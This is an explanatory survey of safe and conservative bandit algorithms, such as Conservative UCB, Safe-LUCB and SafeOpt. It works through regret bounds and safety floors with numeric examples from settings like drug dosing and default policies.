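Wu and colleagues build their algorithm, Conservative UCB, on the standard algorithm UCB. In each round it does the following:

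1. For every alternative arm, calculate a range that probably contains the true mean. The range is the arm's average reward so far, plus or minus a margin of error. After s pulls, one valid margin is √(2 ln(Ks³/δ)/s), where K is the number of alternatives and δ is the tolerated risk of error. The lower end of the range is never less than 0. For the default, both ends are μ₀.
2. Select the arm whose range has the highest upper end. This is the arm that UCB would play.
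3. Calculate the budget as it would stand after playing this arm. Value every past pull, and the proposed one, at the lower end of that arm's current range, then subtract (1 − α)μ₀t.
4. If the result is at least 0, play the selected arm. Otherwise play the default.

If all the ranges are correct, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ, the true budget is at least as large as the calculated one, so the floor holds in every round.

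The third step revalues old pulls whenever the estimates improve. Suppose there is a single alternative arm with a mean of 0.6, δ is 0.01 and, for simplicity, the arm's average reward is always exactly 0.6. The lower end of its range stays at 0 until the learner has pulled it 103 times. Until then every trial needs nine default pulls, so the 103rd trial comes in round 1,030. After that, past trials are credited with a reward above 0, and default pulls become rarer. They stop for good after about 2,270 rounds, of which about 1,590 went to the default. Each of those lost 0.1 compared with the better arm, so the total loss is about 159.

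In this example, the arm's mean of 0.6 is above 0.45, so the true budget was never at risk. The learner lost 159 only because it took so long to establish this.

A second version of the algorithm also estimates the default's mean. It uses the upper end of the default's range to calculate what the default would have earned, and its regret bound is almost the same.

### Why the trap disappears

With arms A and B, a planner that found that A yields −1 was stuck with the safe arm, whose reward of 0 left no slack above the floor. Suppose the floor is now −0.1 a round instead of 0 and applies to the total reward received. Each pull of the safe arm then adds 0.1 of slack. After nine such pulls, the planner can try A without breaching the floor, even if A yields −1. After 34 more, it can try B, even if B yields its worst outcome of −3.5. The planner knows both arms within 45 rounds, and long-run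 welfare is 3.0, the same as with no floor.

This escape depends on the safe arm's slack. If the floor on the total were 0, the planner could never build up a surplus by playing the safe arm, so it could not risk testing A. Likewise, Conservative UCB with α = 0 would play the default forever.

If the safe arm's mean were above the floor, the trap would also disappear under a per-round floor that allows lotteries. With a floor of −0.1, a planner who knows that A is bad can play B with probability 1/10 in every round, and so tests it after ten rounds on average. The running total matters more when the floor applies to the true mean of the arm actually played, so that lotteries don't count. A per-round floor then rules out any arm whose mean might be below it, however long the learner has played safe.

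*Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) shows that lotteries can waste slack too. In its example, a company shows three options with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. A new policy must earn at least 80% as much as the old one, whatever the options are worth. The usual practice of mixing the old policy with a uniformly random choice can safely give the least-shown option at most 20.5% of the traffic. Zhu and Kveton instead reduce every probability to 80% of its old value and give the freed 20% to the options shown least. The first two options then get 26% each, and the policy is still safe.

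### What the floor costs

The obvious way to respect a floor on the total is to build up a reserve before exploring, a method Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst. The learner plays the default until its reserve covers the worst loss that a standard algorithm might cause, then runs that algorithm without further checks. If the worst loss is 500 and each default pull adds 0.05 to the reserve, the learner has to wait 10,000 rounds. In general, BudgetFirst multiplies the standard regret bound by about 1/(αμ₀).

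Conservative UCB adds a separate term instead. Over T rounds, its regret is at most of order

√(KTL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L grows only with the logarithm of T. The first term is the ordinary loss from learning with noisy rewards, and the second bounds the extra loss from respecting the floor. Halving either α or the default's mean doubles the second term.

A rough calculation shows where 1/(αμ₀) comes from. If an arm is worse than the default by Δ, the learner needs about 1/Δ² pulls to detect this. Those pulls lose about 1/Δ in total relative to the default. Each default pull earns αμ₀ more than the floor requires, so offsetting the loss takes about 1/(Δαμ₀) default pulls. If the default is also worse than the best arm by Δ, each default pull loses Δ relative to the best arm. The Δs cancel, leaving a loss of about 1/(αμ₀) for each of the K arms.

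No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Wu and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that respects the floor, there are arms for which the expected regret is at least the larger of

K/(51.5 · αμ₀) and √(KT)/7.2,

provided μ₀ is not too close to 0 or 1. With four alternatives, 10,000 rounds and a default mean of 0.5, the second figure is 28. The first is only 1.6 when α is 0.1, so the result doesn't prove that the floor costs anything there. When α is 0.001, the first figure is 155 and the cost of the floor is real. If α is as small as 1/T, the whole run allows a total loss of only μ₀, and learning is close to impossible.

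These are worst cases. Wu and colleagues also give a more detailed bound, in which the extra term is small if the default is nearly optimal and most other arms are clearly worse. The learner then discards the bad arms quickly and loses little while it plays the default to build up a reserve. But the constants in this bound are large. For the single arm with a mean of 0.6, it guarantees a regret of at most about 9,400 over 100,000 rounds. Never leaving the default would lose 10,000, and the calculation above gave 159.

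When an adversary chooses the rewards, the extra term in Wu and colleagues' bound is larger, of order 1/(αμ₀)² up to logarithms. They don't know whether a better algorithm or proof could shrink it.

### Better bookkeeping and fewer checks

Most of the loss in the example above came from pessimistic estimates of the budget. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, found the same in simulations. A hypothetical version of Conservative UCB with access to the true budget had almost the same regret as UCB with no floor, while the real version had much more. Better planning may not recover the whole difference, because no real learner has that access.

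Garcelon and colleagues make two changes. First, the learner adds up the rewards it has received and subtracts one margin of error from the total, instead of valuing each arm's pulls at the lower end of that arm's range. Good and bad luck on different pulls partly cancel out, so this one margin can be much smaller than the separate margins combined. Second, if the most promising arm fails the budget test, the learner can play the most promising arm that passes instead of returning to the default, as long as that arm might be better than the default.

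They tested both changes on 70 problems with ten arms each, over a million rounds with α = 0.05. On the problem where the improvement was smallest, the new accounts alone reduced regret by 43%, the wider choice of arms alone by 12%, and both together by 51%. They could not prove an improvement of this size, and their regret bound is of the same order as those of earlier algorithms.

They also consider a manager who checks the total only every so often. The learner can then fall below the floor between checks, as long as playing the default until the next check would bring the total back up to it. With a default mean of 0.5, α at 0.1 and a check every 100 rounds, it could begin with ten trials that yield nothing and play the default for the other 90 rounds. The total would be 45, exactly the floor. The learner gets no more worst-case trials than before, but it can run them at the start, when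 information is most useful.

If the checks are far enough apart, the extra term in their regret bound disappears. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' lower bound, which also holds when only the final total matters, because over an interval that long the ordinary loss from learning already exceeds K/(αμ₀). If checks can come at any time without warning, the learner has to meet the floor in every round.

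### Floors on the reward actually received

A company pays its bills from revenue received, which can be lower than the true means suggest. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) therefore applies the floor to the realised total. Its algorithm, GenCB, needs no margins of error for the safety test. Before each round, it checks whether the total received so far would still meet the floor after that round, even if that round earned nothing. If so, a standard bandit algorithm chooses the arm; otherwise, the learner plays the default. The savings example follows this rule, with one trial after nine default pulls.

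The floor then holds with certainty, which was impossible in the model of Riou and colleagues, where any arm could lose money several times in a row. Du and colleagues avoid that problem by assuming that no reward is negative and the default always gives the same known reward. The default's reward may also vary within a known range if the learner adjusts the test, but that range must stay above 0.

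A successful trial immediately allows more trials. Suppose an arm with a mean of 0.6 yields either 0 or 1. If the first trial, in round 10, yields 1, the budget rises from 0.45 to 1, which is enough for two more trials even if both yield 0. On average the learner needs only about 21 default pulls in total. Conservative UCB needed about 1,590, or about 320 with the narrower margins that rewards between 0 and 1 permit. However, the two floors differ, since GenCB adds the rewards from a lucky run on a poor arm to its budget.

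Du and colleagues prove that the floor adds only a fixed amount to expected regret, however many rounds there are. In the bound for Conservative UCB, the extra term grows with the logarithm of T. Zhu and Kveton address the difficulty companies have in changing their policy after every visitor. Their algorithm, SafePE, also has near-optimal regret, and the number of policy changes grows only with the logarithm of T.

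### When people can only compare

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies a learner that receives no numerical rewards. It shows each user two items and finds out only which one the user prefers. Developers use the same kind of feedback to fine-tune language models. An item's score is its probability of beating the best item available, so the best item scores ½. The floor requires the scores of the better item in each pair, added up over the rounds, to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's total.

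Older safety tests can fail when the learner sees only comparisons between items. Comparisons reveal only differences in value, so the learner may never find out how valuable its choices are in absolute terms. Deb and colleagues construct a case in which a learner that reuses an earlier test for numerical rewards has regret proportional to T, even though it knows the baseline's value exactly. Their own test uses only differences in value.

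When the learner falls back on the baseline, showing it next to itself is safe but teaches the learner nothing, because the user chooses between identical items at random. Deb and colleagues instead pair the baseline with whichever promising item would be most informative. Since the floor counts only the better item, the pair is safe whatever the second item is worth, and the learner keeps learning while it builds up a surplus over the floor.

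When an item's value is a weighted sum of its features, the floor adds a term to the regret bound that doesn't grow with T but is proportional to 1/α². No one has shown how much of this term is unavoidable. In simulations with α at 0.05, an algorithm without the floor fell to 84% of the baseline's total and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 rounds. The safe algorithm never fell below 99%, but its regret was 1.39 times that of the algorithm without the floor. Deb and colleagues tuned both algorithms to perform well in ways their proofs don't cover, so the simulations test safety in practice but don't test the guarantee.

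### Does the floor allow a loss that never stops growing?

Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, object that a floor of this kind allows regret proportional to αT. The constraint does allow this. With a default mean of 0.5 and α at 0.1, a learner could play an arm with a mean of 0.45 forever without breaking the floor, and over 10,000 rounds it would earn 500 less than the default. Compared with the best arm, the permitted loss is even larger than the objection suggests, because the learner may also ignore every arm that is better than the default. If the best mean is 0.6, that loss is 1,500 over the same 10,000 rounds.

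In the long run, the algorithms in this section don't lose as much as the floor permits. Conservative UCB's regret against the best arm grows roughly with √T, and its loss compared with the default can't exceed that regret. With four alternatives, and ignoring constants and logarithms, √(KT) is 200 after 10,000 rounds and 2,000 after a million, while the permitted loss compared with the default rises from 500 to 50,000. The objection is serious for someone who knows only that a system satisfies the floor, because the floor doesn't require the system to learn.

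Hu and colleagues want a stronger guarantee. Their algorithm, COMPASS-Hedge, starts close to the baseline and gives more weight to a learning algorithm only after the baseline has proved clearly worse. Its expected loss compared with the baseline is at most of order (log T)². But the algorithm has to see the reward every arm would have given in each round. An investor can get this information by looking up share prices, but a bandit learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose. They cite a 2015 result by Tor Lattimore that if a bandit learner's loss against one fixed arm never exceeds a constant, its regret against another arm must be proportional to T in the worst case.

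A bandit learner must therefore be allowed to lose more relative to the default as T grows, but the permitted loss needn't grow in proportion to T. A designer who knows the number of rounds in advance can set α to 1/√T. For 10,000 rounds, this makes α 0.01 and reduces the permitted loss from 500 to 50. The extra term in Conservative UCB's bound becomes ten times larger, but it still grows only with √T, up to logarithmic factors.

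### The person served in a bad round

A floor on the total reward does not protect a person who gets a poor arm. If each round in the savings example involves a different patient, nine get the default treatment and the tenth may get one whose expected reward is 0.

The protection also becomes weaker as the learner does better. A thousand rounds with an arm whose mean is 0.6 add 150 to the budget, enough to offset 333 consecutive rounds with no reward. The floor would allow this, though a sensible algorithm wouldn't do it. In Deb and colleagues' model, the floor doesn't apply to the second item shown to a user, so that item can be very poor even in a round that counts as safe.

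A planner can run trials at the same average rate without singling out the tenth patient. If every patient has a 90% chance of the default and a 10% chance of an arm that might yield nothing, each has an expected reward of at least 0.45 before the draw, so the expected total still meets the floor. Once the planner has found an arm with a mean of 0.6, it can raise the chance of a trial to 25%. It can't carry unused slack over to later patients, so even after a long run of good results, each patient's expected reward must be at least 0.45.

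## What if rewards are noisy and safety has to be estimated?

A per-round floor is hardest to meet when the learner has no prior and sees only noisy rewards. If the floor applies to the arm actually played, the learner can't play any arm whose mean might be below it. When the arms are unrelated, the learner therefore has to play the safe arm forever. Researchers avoid this by assuming that one arm's rewards give information about the others, by applying the floor to a lottery over arms, or by tolerating a few violations.

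### Learning about one arm from another

In a linear bandit, each arm x is a list of d numbers, such as the doses of d drugs, and its expected reward is the weighted sum

⟨x, θ⟩ = x₁θ₁ + … + x_dθ_d.

The same unknown weights θ apply to every arm, so knowing them would give the mean of every arm, including untried ones. The arms usually form a continuous range, so the learner can change a dose in arbitrarily small steps.

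The learner estimates θ from past rewards by least squares and surrounds the estimate with a confidence region, which contains every value of θ that the data haven't yet ruled out. The region is narrow in directions the learner has often tried and wide in the others. For any arm x, it implies a margin of error

m(x) = β√(xᵀV⁻¹x), with V = λI + Σ xₛxₛᵀ,

where the sum runs over the arms played so far, λ is a small constant that steadies the estimate, and β grows slowly with the number of rounds. The learner then follows two rules. It keeps only the arms whose estimated reward minus m(x) is at or above the floor. Among those, it plays the arm with the highest estimated reward plus m(x). It is therefore pessimistic about safety and optimistic about reward.

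For example, a clinic might test a single drug that helps more at higher doses, but whose average toxicity may not exceed 10. (A ceiling on toxicity works like a floor on reward.) Toxicity is proportional to the dose, and the clinic knows from earlier studies only that each milligram adds at most 4. The true figure is 2, so doses up to 5 mg are safe, but the clinic has to start at 10/4 = 2.5 mg.

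Suppose measured toxicity varies between patients with a standard deviation of 2. The clinic treats patients in groups of 16 and gives each group the largest dose it knows to be safe, using a margin of two standard errors. For simplicity, assume its estimate is always exactly right.

| Patients treated | Margin of error, per mg | Largest dose known to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.5 mg |
| 16 | 0.40 | 4.17 mg |
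| 32 | 0.21 | 4.53 mg |
| 48 | 0.15 | 4.65 mg |

The higher doses also speed up learning, because the drug's effect is larger relative to the noise. If all 48 patients had received 2.5 mg, the clinic would know only that 4.48 mg is safe. The dose never reaches 5 mg, but after 1,000 patients it is about 4.94 mg.

### When the best arm lies on the limit

Amani and colleagues apply this method to arms with many components. Their learner chooses an arm x to minimise the loss ⟨x, μ⟩ while keeping μᵀBx at or below c, where μ is unknown and B and c are known. One of their examples is a power grid operator managing demand without overloading the network. The learner never observes μᵀBx, but each loss provides information about it because both depend on μ.

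Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, has two phases:

1. For the first T′ rounds, it picks arms at random from a small starting set. If S is a known upper bound on the length of μ, this set contains the arms for which the length of Bx is at most c/S. They meet the limit whatever μ is, like the first dose of 2.5 mg.
2. In every later round, it updates the confidence region and keeps the arms that meet the limit for every μ in the region. It then plays the arm with the lowest loss under the most favourable μ in the region.

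Regret depends on Δ, the distance between the best safe arm and the limit. If Δ is positive and the learner knows it, regret is of order √T, up to logarithms, as in a linear bandit with no safety limit. If the best safe arm lies exactly on the limit, regret rises to order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret would be 10,000 instead of 1,000.

A rough calculation shows where these rates come from. After T′ rounds of random play, the margin of error is about 1/√T′. If Δ is 0.1, the learner needs about 100 rounds before the best arm enters its safe set. If Δ is 0, the best arm may never enter the set, and the learner falls short of it by about 1/√T′ in each remaining round. Its total loss is then about T′ + T/√T′, which is smallest when T′ is about T^(2/3).

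The calculation assumes that only the first phase helps to locate the limit. In the dose example the best dose is also on the limit, but every later patient improves the estimate, so the total shortfall grows only with √T. Later algorithms achieve similarly slow growth for many components. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, report that a modified version of their method has regret of order √T log T in the setting of Amani and colleagues. The slower rate therefore seems to be a weakness of Safe-LUCB and its analysis. According to *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (2023), work that models rewards as curved functions, using a tool called a Gaussian process, typically avoids the difficulty by assuming that the best action is not on the limit.

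### Small steps from a known baseline

Moradipari and colleagues set the floor at a fraction 1 − α of the reward of a baseline arm that the learner already knows. If the baseline's reward is 0.5 and α is 0.1, every arm played must have a mean of at least 0.45. At first the confidence region is so large that the learner may not be able to show that any arm is safe. It then blends the baseline x_b with a random direction ζ of length 1:

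x = (1 − ρ)x_b + ρζ.

A blend is itself an arm, like a pill that contains 97.5% of the usual dose plus a trace of something new, and its mean reward must meet the floor. A lottery instead picks one arm or the other.

Let S be an upper bound on the length of θ, so that the reward in a random direction is at least −S. If the baseline's reward always lies between r_l and r_h, the blend is safe for any weight ρ up to

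αr_l / (S + r_h).

With α = 0.1, r_l = 0.5 and S = r_h = 1, the weight is 0.1 × 0.5/(1 + 1) = 0.025. If the baseline reward is 0.5, the worst-case expected reward is 0.975 × 0.5 − 0.025 × 1 = 0.4625, which is still above the floor of 0.45. The weight is smaller than necessary here because the formula covers baseline rewards of up to 1. A learner who knows that the current baseline earns exactly 0.5 could raise the weight to 0.1 × 0.5/(1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.033, which would bring the worst case down to the floor.

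Such small steps make learning slow. A step of 0.025 produces a signal one fortieth as large as a full step does, so the learner needs 40² = 1,600 times as many rounds to reach the same precision. With two components and noise of standard deviation 0.1, reducing the standard error of an unexplored weight to 0.1 takes about 3,200 rounds, compared with two rounds if the learner could take full steps in random directions.

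The learner can stop blending once it can show that the best arm is safe. If the best arm beats the baseline by κ, it beats the floor by κ + αr, where r is the baseline's reward. Twice the margin of error must fall below that distance. Moradipari and colleagues prove that the number of blending rounds grows only logarithmically with T. The overall regret is of order √T log T for their UCB version and √T (log T)^(3/2) for their Thompson sampling version, which draws a plausible θ at random and plays the arm that is best for that θ.

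They state that the number of blending rounds is proportional to 1/α⁴, so halving α would multiply it by 16. Their theorem implies a smaller increase if the learner knows a positive lower bound on κ in advance. Halving α then quarters the information in each step but hardly changes the precision required, so for small α the number of rounds only about quadruples. If the learner doesn't know the baseline's reward, it has to compare a pessimistic estimate of each new arm with an optimistic estimate of the baseline, which multiplies the bound by less than four.

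They also simulate a case with α = 0.2, a baseline reward of 0.5 and a floor of 0.4. The learner begins with blends that earn about 0.475 on average, later moves to better arms, and never falls below the floor. But the published rule and parameters would require it to blend for more than 50,000 rounds, and the plot covers only 3,000. The simulation presumably used a less cautious rule, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast the algorithm in the proofs would learn.

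Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm, SEGE, also uses blends, but it builds them around whichever arm has the highest lower bound on its reward. In the example above, the baseline's slack of 0.05 allows a weight of 0.033. Once the learner is sure that some other arm earns at least 0.6, the slack grows to 0.15 and the weight can rise to 0.094, which makes each round about eight times as informative. In the fixed-reward model, a planner who had found a good arm could likewise use it to test the rest.

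When not exploring, SEGE plays the arm that looks best on current estimates, provided that arm's lower bound meets the floor. SEGE's expected regret is of order √T log T, close to the unavoidable √T. The proof requires the set of arms to be an ellipsoid, whereas Moradipari and colleagues allow any bounded convex set that contains all arms of length up to 1. They report that the analysis of SEGE also allows up to about √T rounds of baseline play, far more than their own logarithmic figure.

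### What slack is worth

With a list of unrelated arms, there is nothing to blend, but the learner can hold a lottery. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, study this case. Each arm has an unknown mean reward and an unknown mean cost, both between 0 and 1, and the expected cost of the lottery must be at most τ in every round. One arm is known to cost c₀, which is less than τ, so its slack is s = τ − c₀. For K arms, regret is at most of order

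√(KT) / s,

up to logarithms. For linear arms with d components, it is d√T/s.

The slack s first limits how often the learner can try an arm it knows nothing about. Since such an arm might cost 1, a safe lottery can give it a weight of at most s/(s + 1 − τ). With τ = 0.2 and a safe arm that costs 0.1, the maximum weight is 1/9, so one test takes at least nine rounds on average. If the safe arm costs 0.19, a test takes at least 81 rounds on average.

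Slack still matters once the learner has data. Suppose the best safe lottery costs exactly τ and the learner's estimate of that cost has a margin of error w. The estimate could be too high by w, and the learner adds another w out of caution, so the lottery may appear to cost τ + 2w. The learner can still use it by mixing in the safe arm, but its share can then be at most s/(s + 2w), where s is the slack. With w = 0.02, the share is 71% if s is 0.1 and 20% if s is 0.01. The reward lost is roughly proportional to w/s. Since w shrinks like 1/√t as data accumulate, the total loss over T rounds grows like √T/s.

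This caution could also keep the learner from ever finding the best lottery. Pacchiano and colleagues prevent that by making the learner extra optimistic about rewards. They multiply the margin of error for rewards by (2 + s)/s, which is 21 when s is 0.1 and 201 when s is 0.01. A learner who doesn't know the slack can first play the safe arm until it has a good enough estimate. With m limits, the best safe lottery needs at most m + 1 arms, so with one limit it needs at most two, as in the lotteries of Bahar and colleagues.

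The bound is useful only after many rounds, because regret can't exceed T anyway. With four arms, ignoring constants and logarithms, √(KT)/s falls below T after 400 rounds if s is 0.1 and after 40,000 if s is 0.01.

Pacchiano and colleagues also prove a lower bound for their problem. Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026), in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits*, prove one that shows the effect of slack directly. They consider a learner that can query a quantum process for its rewards and costs, for example to find the best microwave pulse for reading out a qubit. A quantum learner can estimate averages from far fewer queries, and their algorithm's regret grows only with powers of log T instead of √T. But the bound still contains the factor

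1 + Δ₀/s,

where Δ₀ is the gap in reward between the safe arm and the best safe arm. They also show that for any learner that stays safe with probability at least 3/4, some problem exists in which it has at least an even chance of losing an amount of order

Δ₀ × min(T, 1/s).

This holds even if the learner knows the slack exactly. It also applies to ordinary learners, because a quantum learner can always measure a query's result and treat it as an ordinary noisy sample.

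An ordinary learner should do worse. With slack s, it can take only steps of about size s at first, so the signal is proportional to s while the noise stays the same. It therefore needs about 1/s² rounds to find out whether a direction is safe. If s is 0.01, that is about 10,000 rounds, compared with about 100 for a quantum learner.

When the slack reaches zero, the safe weight is zero in both a blend and a lottery. The learner then plays the baseline forever and loses Δ₀ every round, like the planner in the second section who found that arm A was bad. Without a prior, the learner has no promising arm, such as the river road, to supply slack instead.

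Linear rewards offer one way around this problem. If the baseline has a positive reward and is smaller than the rules allow, a scaled-up copy must earn more. In the simulation by Moradipari and colleagues, scaling the baseline up to the maximum size raises its reward from 0.5 to 0.6402, while the best arm earns 0.6403, so a learner that fully trusted the linear model would hardly need to explore. But linearity is a strong assumption, since doubling a dose, for example, rarely doubles the benefit.

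Sharing data lets learners get more information from the same slack. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, N learners play the same arm and average their observations, which reduces the noise in their estimate by a factor of √N. The largest safe weight on the exploratory part of a blend is still αr_l/(S + r_h), however many learners take part. As long as α and the baseline's reward stay well above zero, the floor adds only a lower-order term to regret.

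That floor applies to the average reward across all the learners, so it does not protect each one individually. Suppose two clinics each have a baseline reward of 0.5, and a new treatment earns 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. The average is still 0.5, so the treatment meets a floor of 0.45, although patients at the second clinic do much worse.

### Allowing a few violations

*Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* objects to the lotteries of Pacchiano and colleagues because the best safe lottery can keep harming people even after the learner has nothing left to learn. In the paper's example, the first arm has a reward of 0.5 and no risk, while the second has a reward of 1 and is certain to cause harm. If the tolerated risk is 0.1, the best safe lottery plays the second arm 10% of the time forever. Over 10,000 rounds it harms about 1,000 people, although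 each person faced only a 10% risk before the draw. In *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025), the limit also applies only to the lottery, not to the arm drawn. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, 2024) treats both a limit on the expected cost and a limit that must hold with high probability.

The 2022 proposal judges each arm separately but lets the learner make mistakes. In every round, the learner pays a penalty equal to the larger of two amounts:

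- the reward lost compared with the best safe arm
- the excess of the arm's mean risk over the tolerated level.

A high reward therefore can't make up for an unsafe arm, and a slight excess of risk counts for less than a large one.

The learner first plays each arm once. After that, it rules out an arm only if even an optimistic estimate of its risk exceeds the limit, and it plays the remaining arm with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. It is optimistic about both safety and reward, while the other methods in this section are pessimistic about safety. It doesn't need a safe arm to start from, and its regret bound doesn't depend on slack. It also avoids the trap, because it keeps trying every arm that might be both safe and best.

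In the two-arm example, the learner plays the harmful arm fewer than ten times in 10,000 rounds. An arm closer to the limit takes longer to rule out. For an arm with mean risk ν above the tolerated level α, the main term in the expected number of plays is at most about

log T / (ν log(ν/α) + (1 − ν) log((1 − ν)/(1 − α))).

With α = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, this gives about 60 plays if the risk is 0.3 and about 750 if it is 0.15. If the risk is the probability of a side effect, the first arm causes about 12 more side effects than the limit allows, and the second about 38 more. These figures leave out terms that grow more slowly with T. If an arm is also clearly worse than the best safe arm, the learner may drop it sooner.

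Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm. The paper's example is a drug trial in which a few patients have more nausea than intended while researchers look for an effective dose. Most people would accept that if the patients knew about it and the nausea passed. The same rule would be indefensible if the side effect were death, because the learner tries every arm at least once and the early patients have no protection. The rule is also unsuitable when many arms are slightly too risky, since each may need hundreds of plays.

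### Floors on what actually happens

All the limits so far concern averages, whereas Dragazis and Pacchiano limit the realised cost in each round. In their model, a patient with characteristics X receives a dose a, and the realised cost is

C = g(a) × (c(X) + noise),

where c(X) is the patient's expected toxicity at full dose. The function g is known and rises from 0 at no dose to 1 at full dose. The cost stays at or below τ with probability at least 1 − δ if

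g(a) × (c(X) + κ√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ τ,

where κ is an upper bound on the size of the noise.

Suppose c(X) = 0.5, κ = 0.2 and τ = 0.5. A limit on expected cost allows the full dose, but if the noise were symmetric, about half of such patients would then have a realised cost above 0.5. With δ = 0.01, the limit on realised cost requires g(a) to be at most 0.5/(0.5 + 0.607) = 0.45. This maximum is low partly because the clinic doesn't know the shape of the noise. If it knew the noise was normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, it could raise g(a) to 0.52 and still keep the risk at 1%.

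The clinic doesn't know c(X) either, so the algorithm uses the highest value consistent with the data, and the dose can rise as the estimate improves. The algorithm doesn't need a known safe arm, because a dose of zero has no cost. The slack is then all of τ, so the regret bound contains a term proportional to 1/τ. For linear rewards and costs with d components, regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

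The bound doesn't depend on δ, but it also doesn't count the benefit lost to the floor, because Dragazis and Pacchiano measure regret against the best dose that meets the same limit. In the example, patients get 45% of the expected benefit of the full dose no matter how much the clinic learns.

In Dragazis and Pacchiano's experiments, the realised cost exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds under their algorithm, compared with 13% to 24% under one that limits only the expected cost. The second algorithm wasn't designed to meet the stricter limit, and they acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely appropriate. But the gap shows that a limit on averages gives individuals little protection when outcomes vary widely. They also tested their algorithm on NASA battery data, with electric current as the dose and temperature as the cost. They fitted a linear model to about half of the data and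 treated it as the truth, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when the linear assumption is wrong.

The tolerated risk applies to each round separately. With δ = 0.01 and 10,000 patients, an average of up to 100 could exceed the limit without breaking the guarantee. Reducing δ to 0.0001 lowers that number to one and reduces g(a) from 0.45 to 0.37.

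## When can no safe plan reach the best arm?

The learners in the last section could estimate an untried arm's reward because every arm's reward depended on the same few weights. A weaker assumption is that similar arms have similar rewards. A doctor adjusting an implanted electrode may not know what each setting does, but may know that a small change can't make a large difference. One test then gives evidence about nearby settings, and the learner can work outwards from a setting known to be safe, though how far it gets depends on the rewards it finds on the way.

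### A row of nine arms

Suppose nine arms stand in a row, with fixed rewards that the learner doesn't know:

| Arm | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Every arm the learner plays must have a reward of at least 0, the safety floor. The learner knows that arm 0 is safe and that the rewards of neighbouring arms differ by at most L = 1. If a tested arm x′ has reward f(x′), an arm x that is d(x′, x) places away must have a reward of at least f(x′) − L·d(x′, x). The learner may play x if this lower bound is at least 0 for at least one tested arm x′.

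Arm 0 yields 2, which certifies arms 1 and 2 as safe. Arm 2 yields 1, so arm 3 is worth at least 0 and the learner may test it. Arm 3 yields 0.5, so arm 4 could be worth as little as −0.5, and no other tested arm gives a better guarantee. The learner therefore never tries arm 4 and can't find out that all nine arms are safe. It returns to arm 0 and gets 2 a round forever, while arm 8 would have given 4.

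Here a test never takes away a guarantee that the learner already has, so every order of tests ends with the same four arms. The planner therefore can't improve its chances by choosing the order, as it could with arms A and B by testing B first. The long-run planning loss is zero, and the floor causes the whole loss of 2 a round.

Knowing the differences more exactly wouldn't help much either. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that a single limit L has to cover the steepest part of the reward function, which slows the learner down where the function is flat. The true difference between arms 3 and 4 is only 0.3, and a learner who knew this could test arm 4. But arm 4 yields 0.2 and the next difference is 0.8, so under any correct limit on that difference, arm 5 could still be worth −0.6. To rule this out, the learner would have to know that rewards rise from arm 4 to arm 5.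 Lowering the floor to −0.8 would let the learner test every arm, and nobody would in fact get less than 0.2.

### How SafeOpt explores

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, study this problem with noisy rewards. Since a noisy reward can be estimated only up to some error ε, they define the arms that a learner can certify in one step from a set S as

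R(S) = S ∪ {x : f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ in S},

where h is the floor. Starting from the arms known to be safe and repeating this step until it adds nothing new gives the reachable set. In the row of nine, an error of 0.1 is enough to remove arm 3 from it, because arm 2 then guarantees only 1 − 0.1 − 1 = −0.1. A learner with this accuracy can't certify any arm outside the reachable set, so Sui and colleagues compare their algorithm with the best arm inside it.

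The algorithm, SafeOpt, models the rewards with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. The model gives each arm an estimate and a confidence interval, which is narrow near arms that the learner has often tested. In each round, SafeOpt uses the intervals to form three sets:

- **The safe set** contains every arm that the lower end of some safe arm's interval certifies.
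- **The expanders** are safe arms that would certify a new arm if their reward were at the upper end of their interval.
- **The potential maximisers** are safe arms that could still be the best, because the upper end of their interval is at least as high as the lower end of every other safe arm's.

SafeOpt then plays the arm with the widest interval among the expanders and potential maximisers. Suppose the interval for arm 3 runs from 0.1 to 1.2 and the one for arm 0 from 1.8 to 2.2. Arm 3 can't be the best arm, but it is an expander, because a reward of 1.2 would certify arm 4. Once further tests bring the upper end below 1, arm 3 is no longer an expander, and SafeOpt stops playing it.

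With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt plays only safe arms and, after enough rounds, identifies an arm within ε of the best reachable one. The number of rounds the proof requires grows with the size of the reachable set and with 1/ε².

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with SAFE-UCB and GP-UCB on 100 random functions over a grid of 2,500 arms, with 100 different starting arms for each function. SAFE-UCB plays the certified arm with the highest optimistic estimate. It sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it didn't test low-reward arms near the edge of the safe set. SafeOpt avoided this planning loss and had lower regret on average. GP-UCB, which ignores safety, found arms better than any in the reachable set, so its regret against the best reachable arm was negative. SafeOpt can't match this because the safety floor keeps it from reaching those arms. GP-UCB also played a number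 of unsafe arms.

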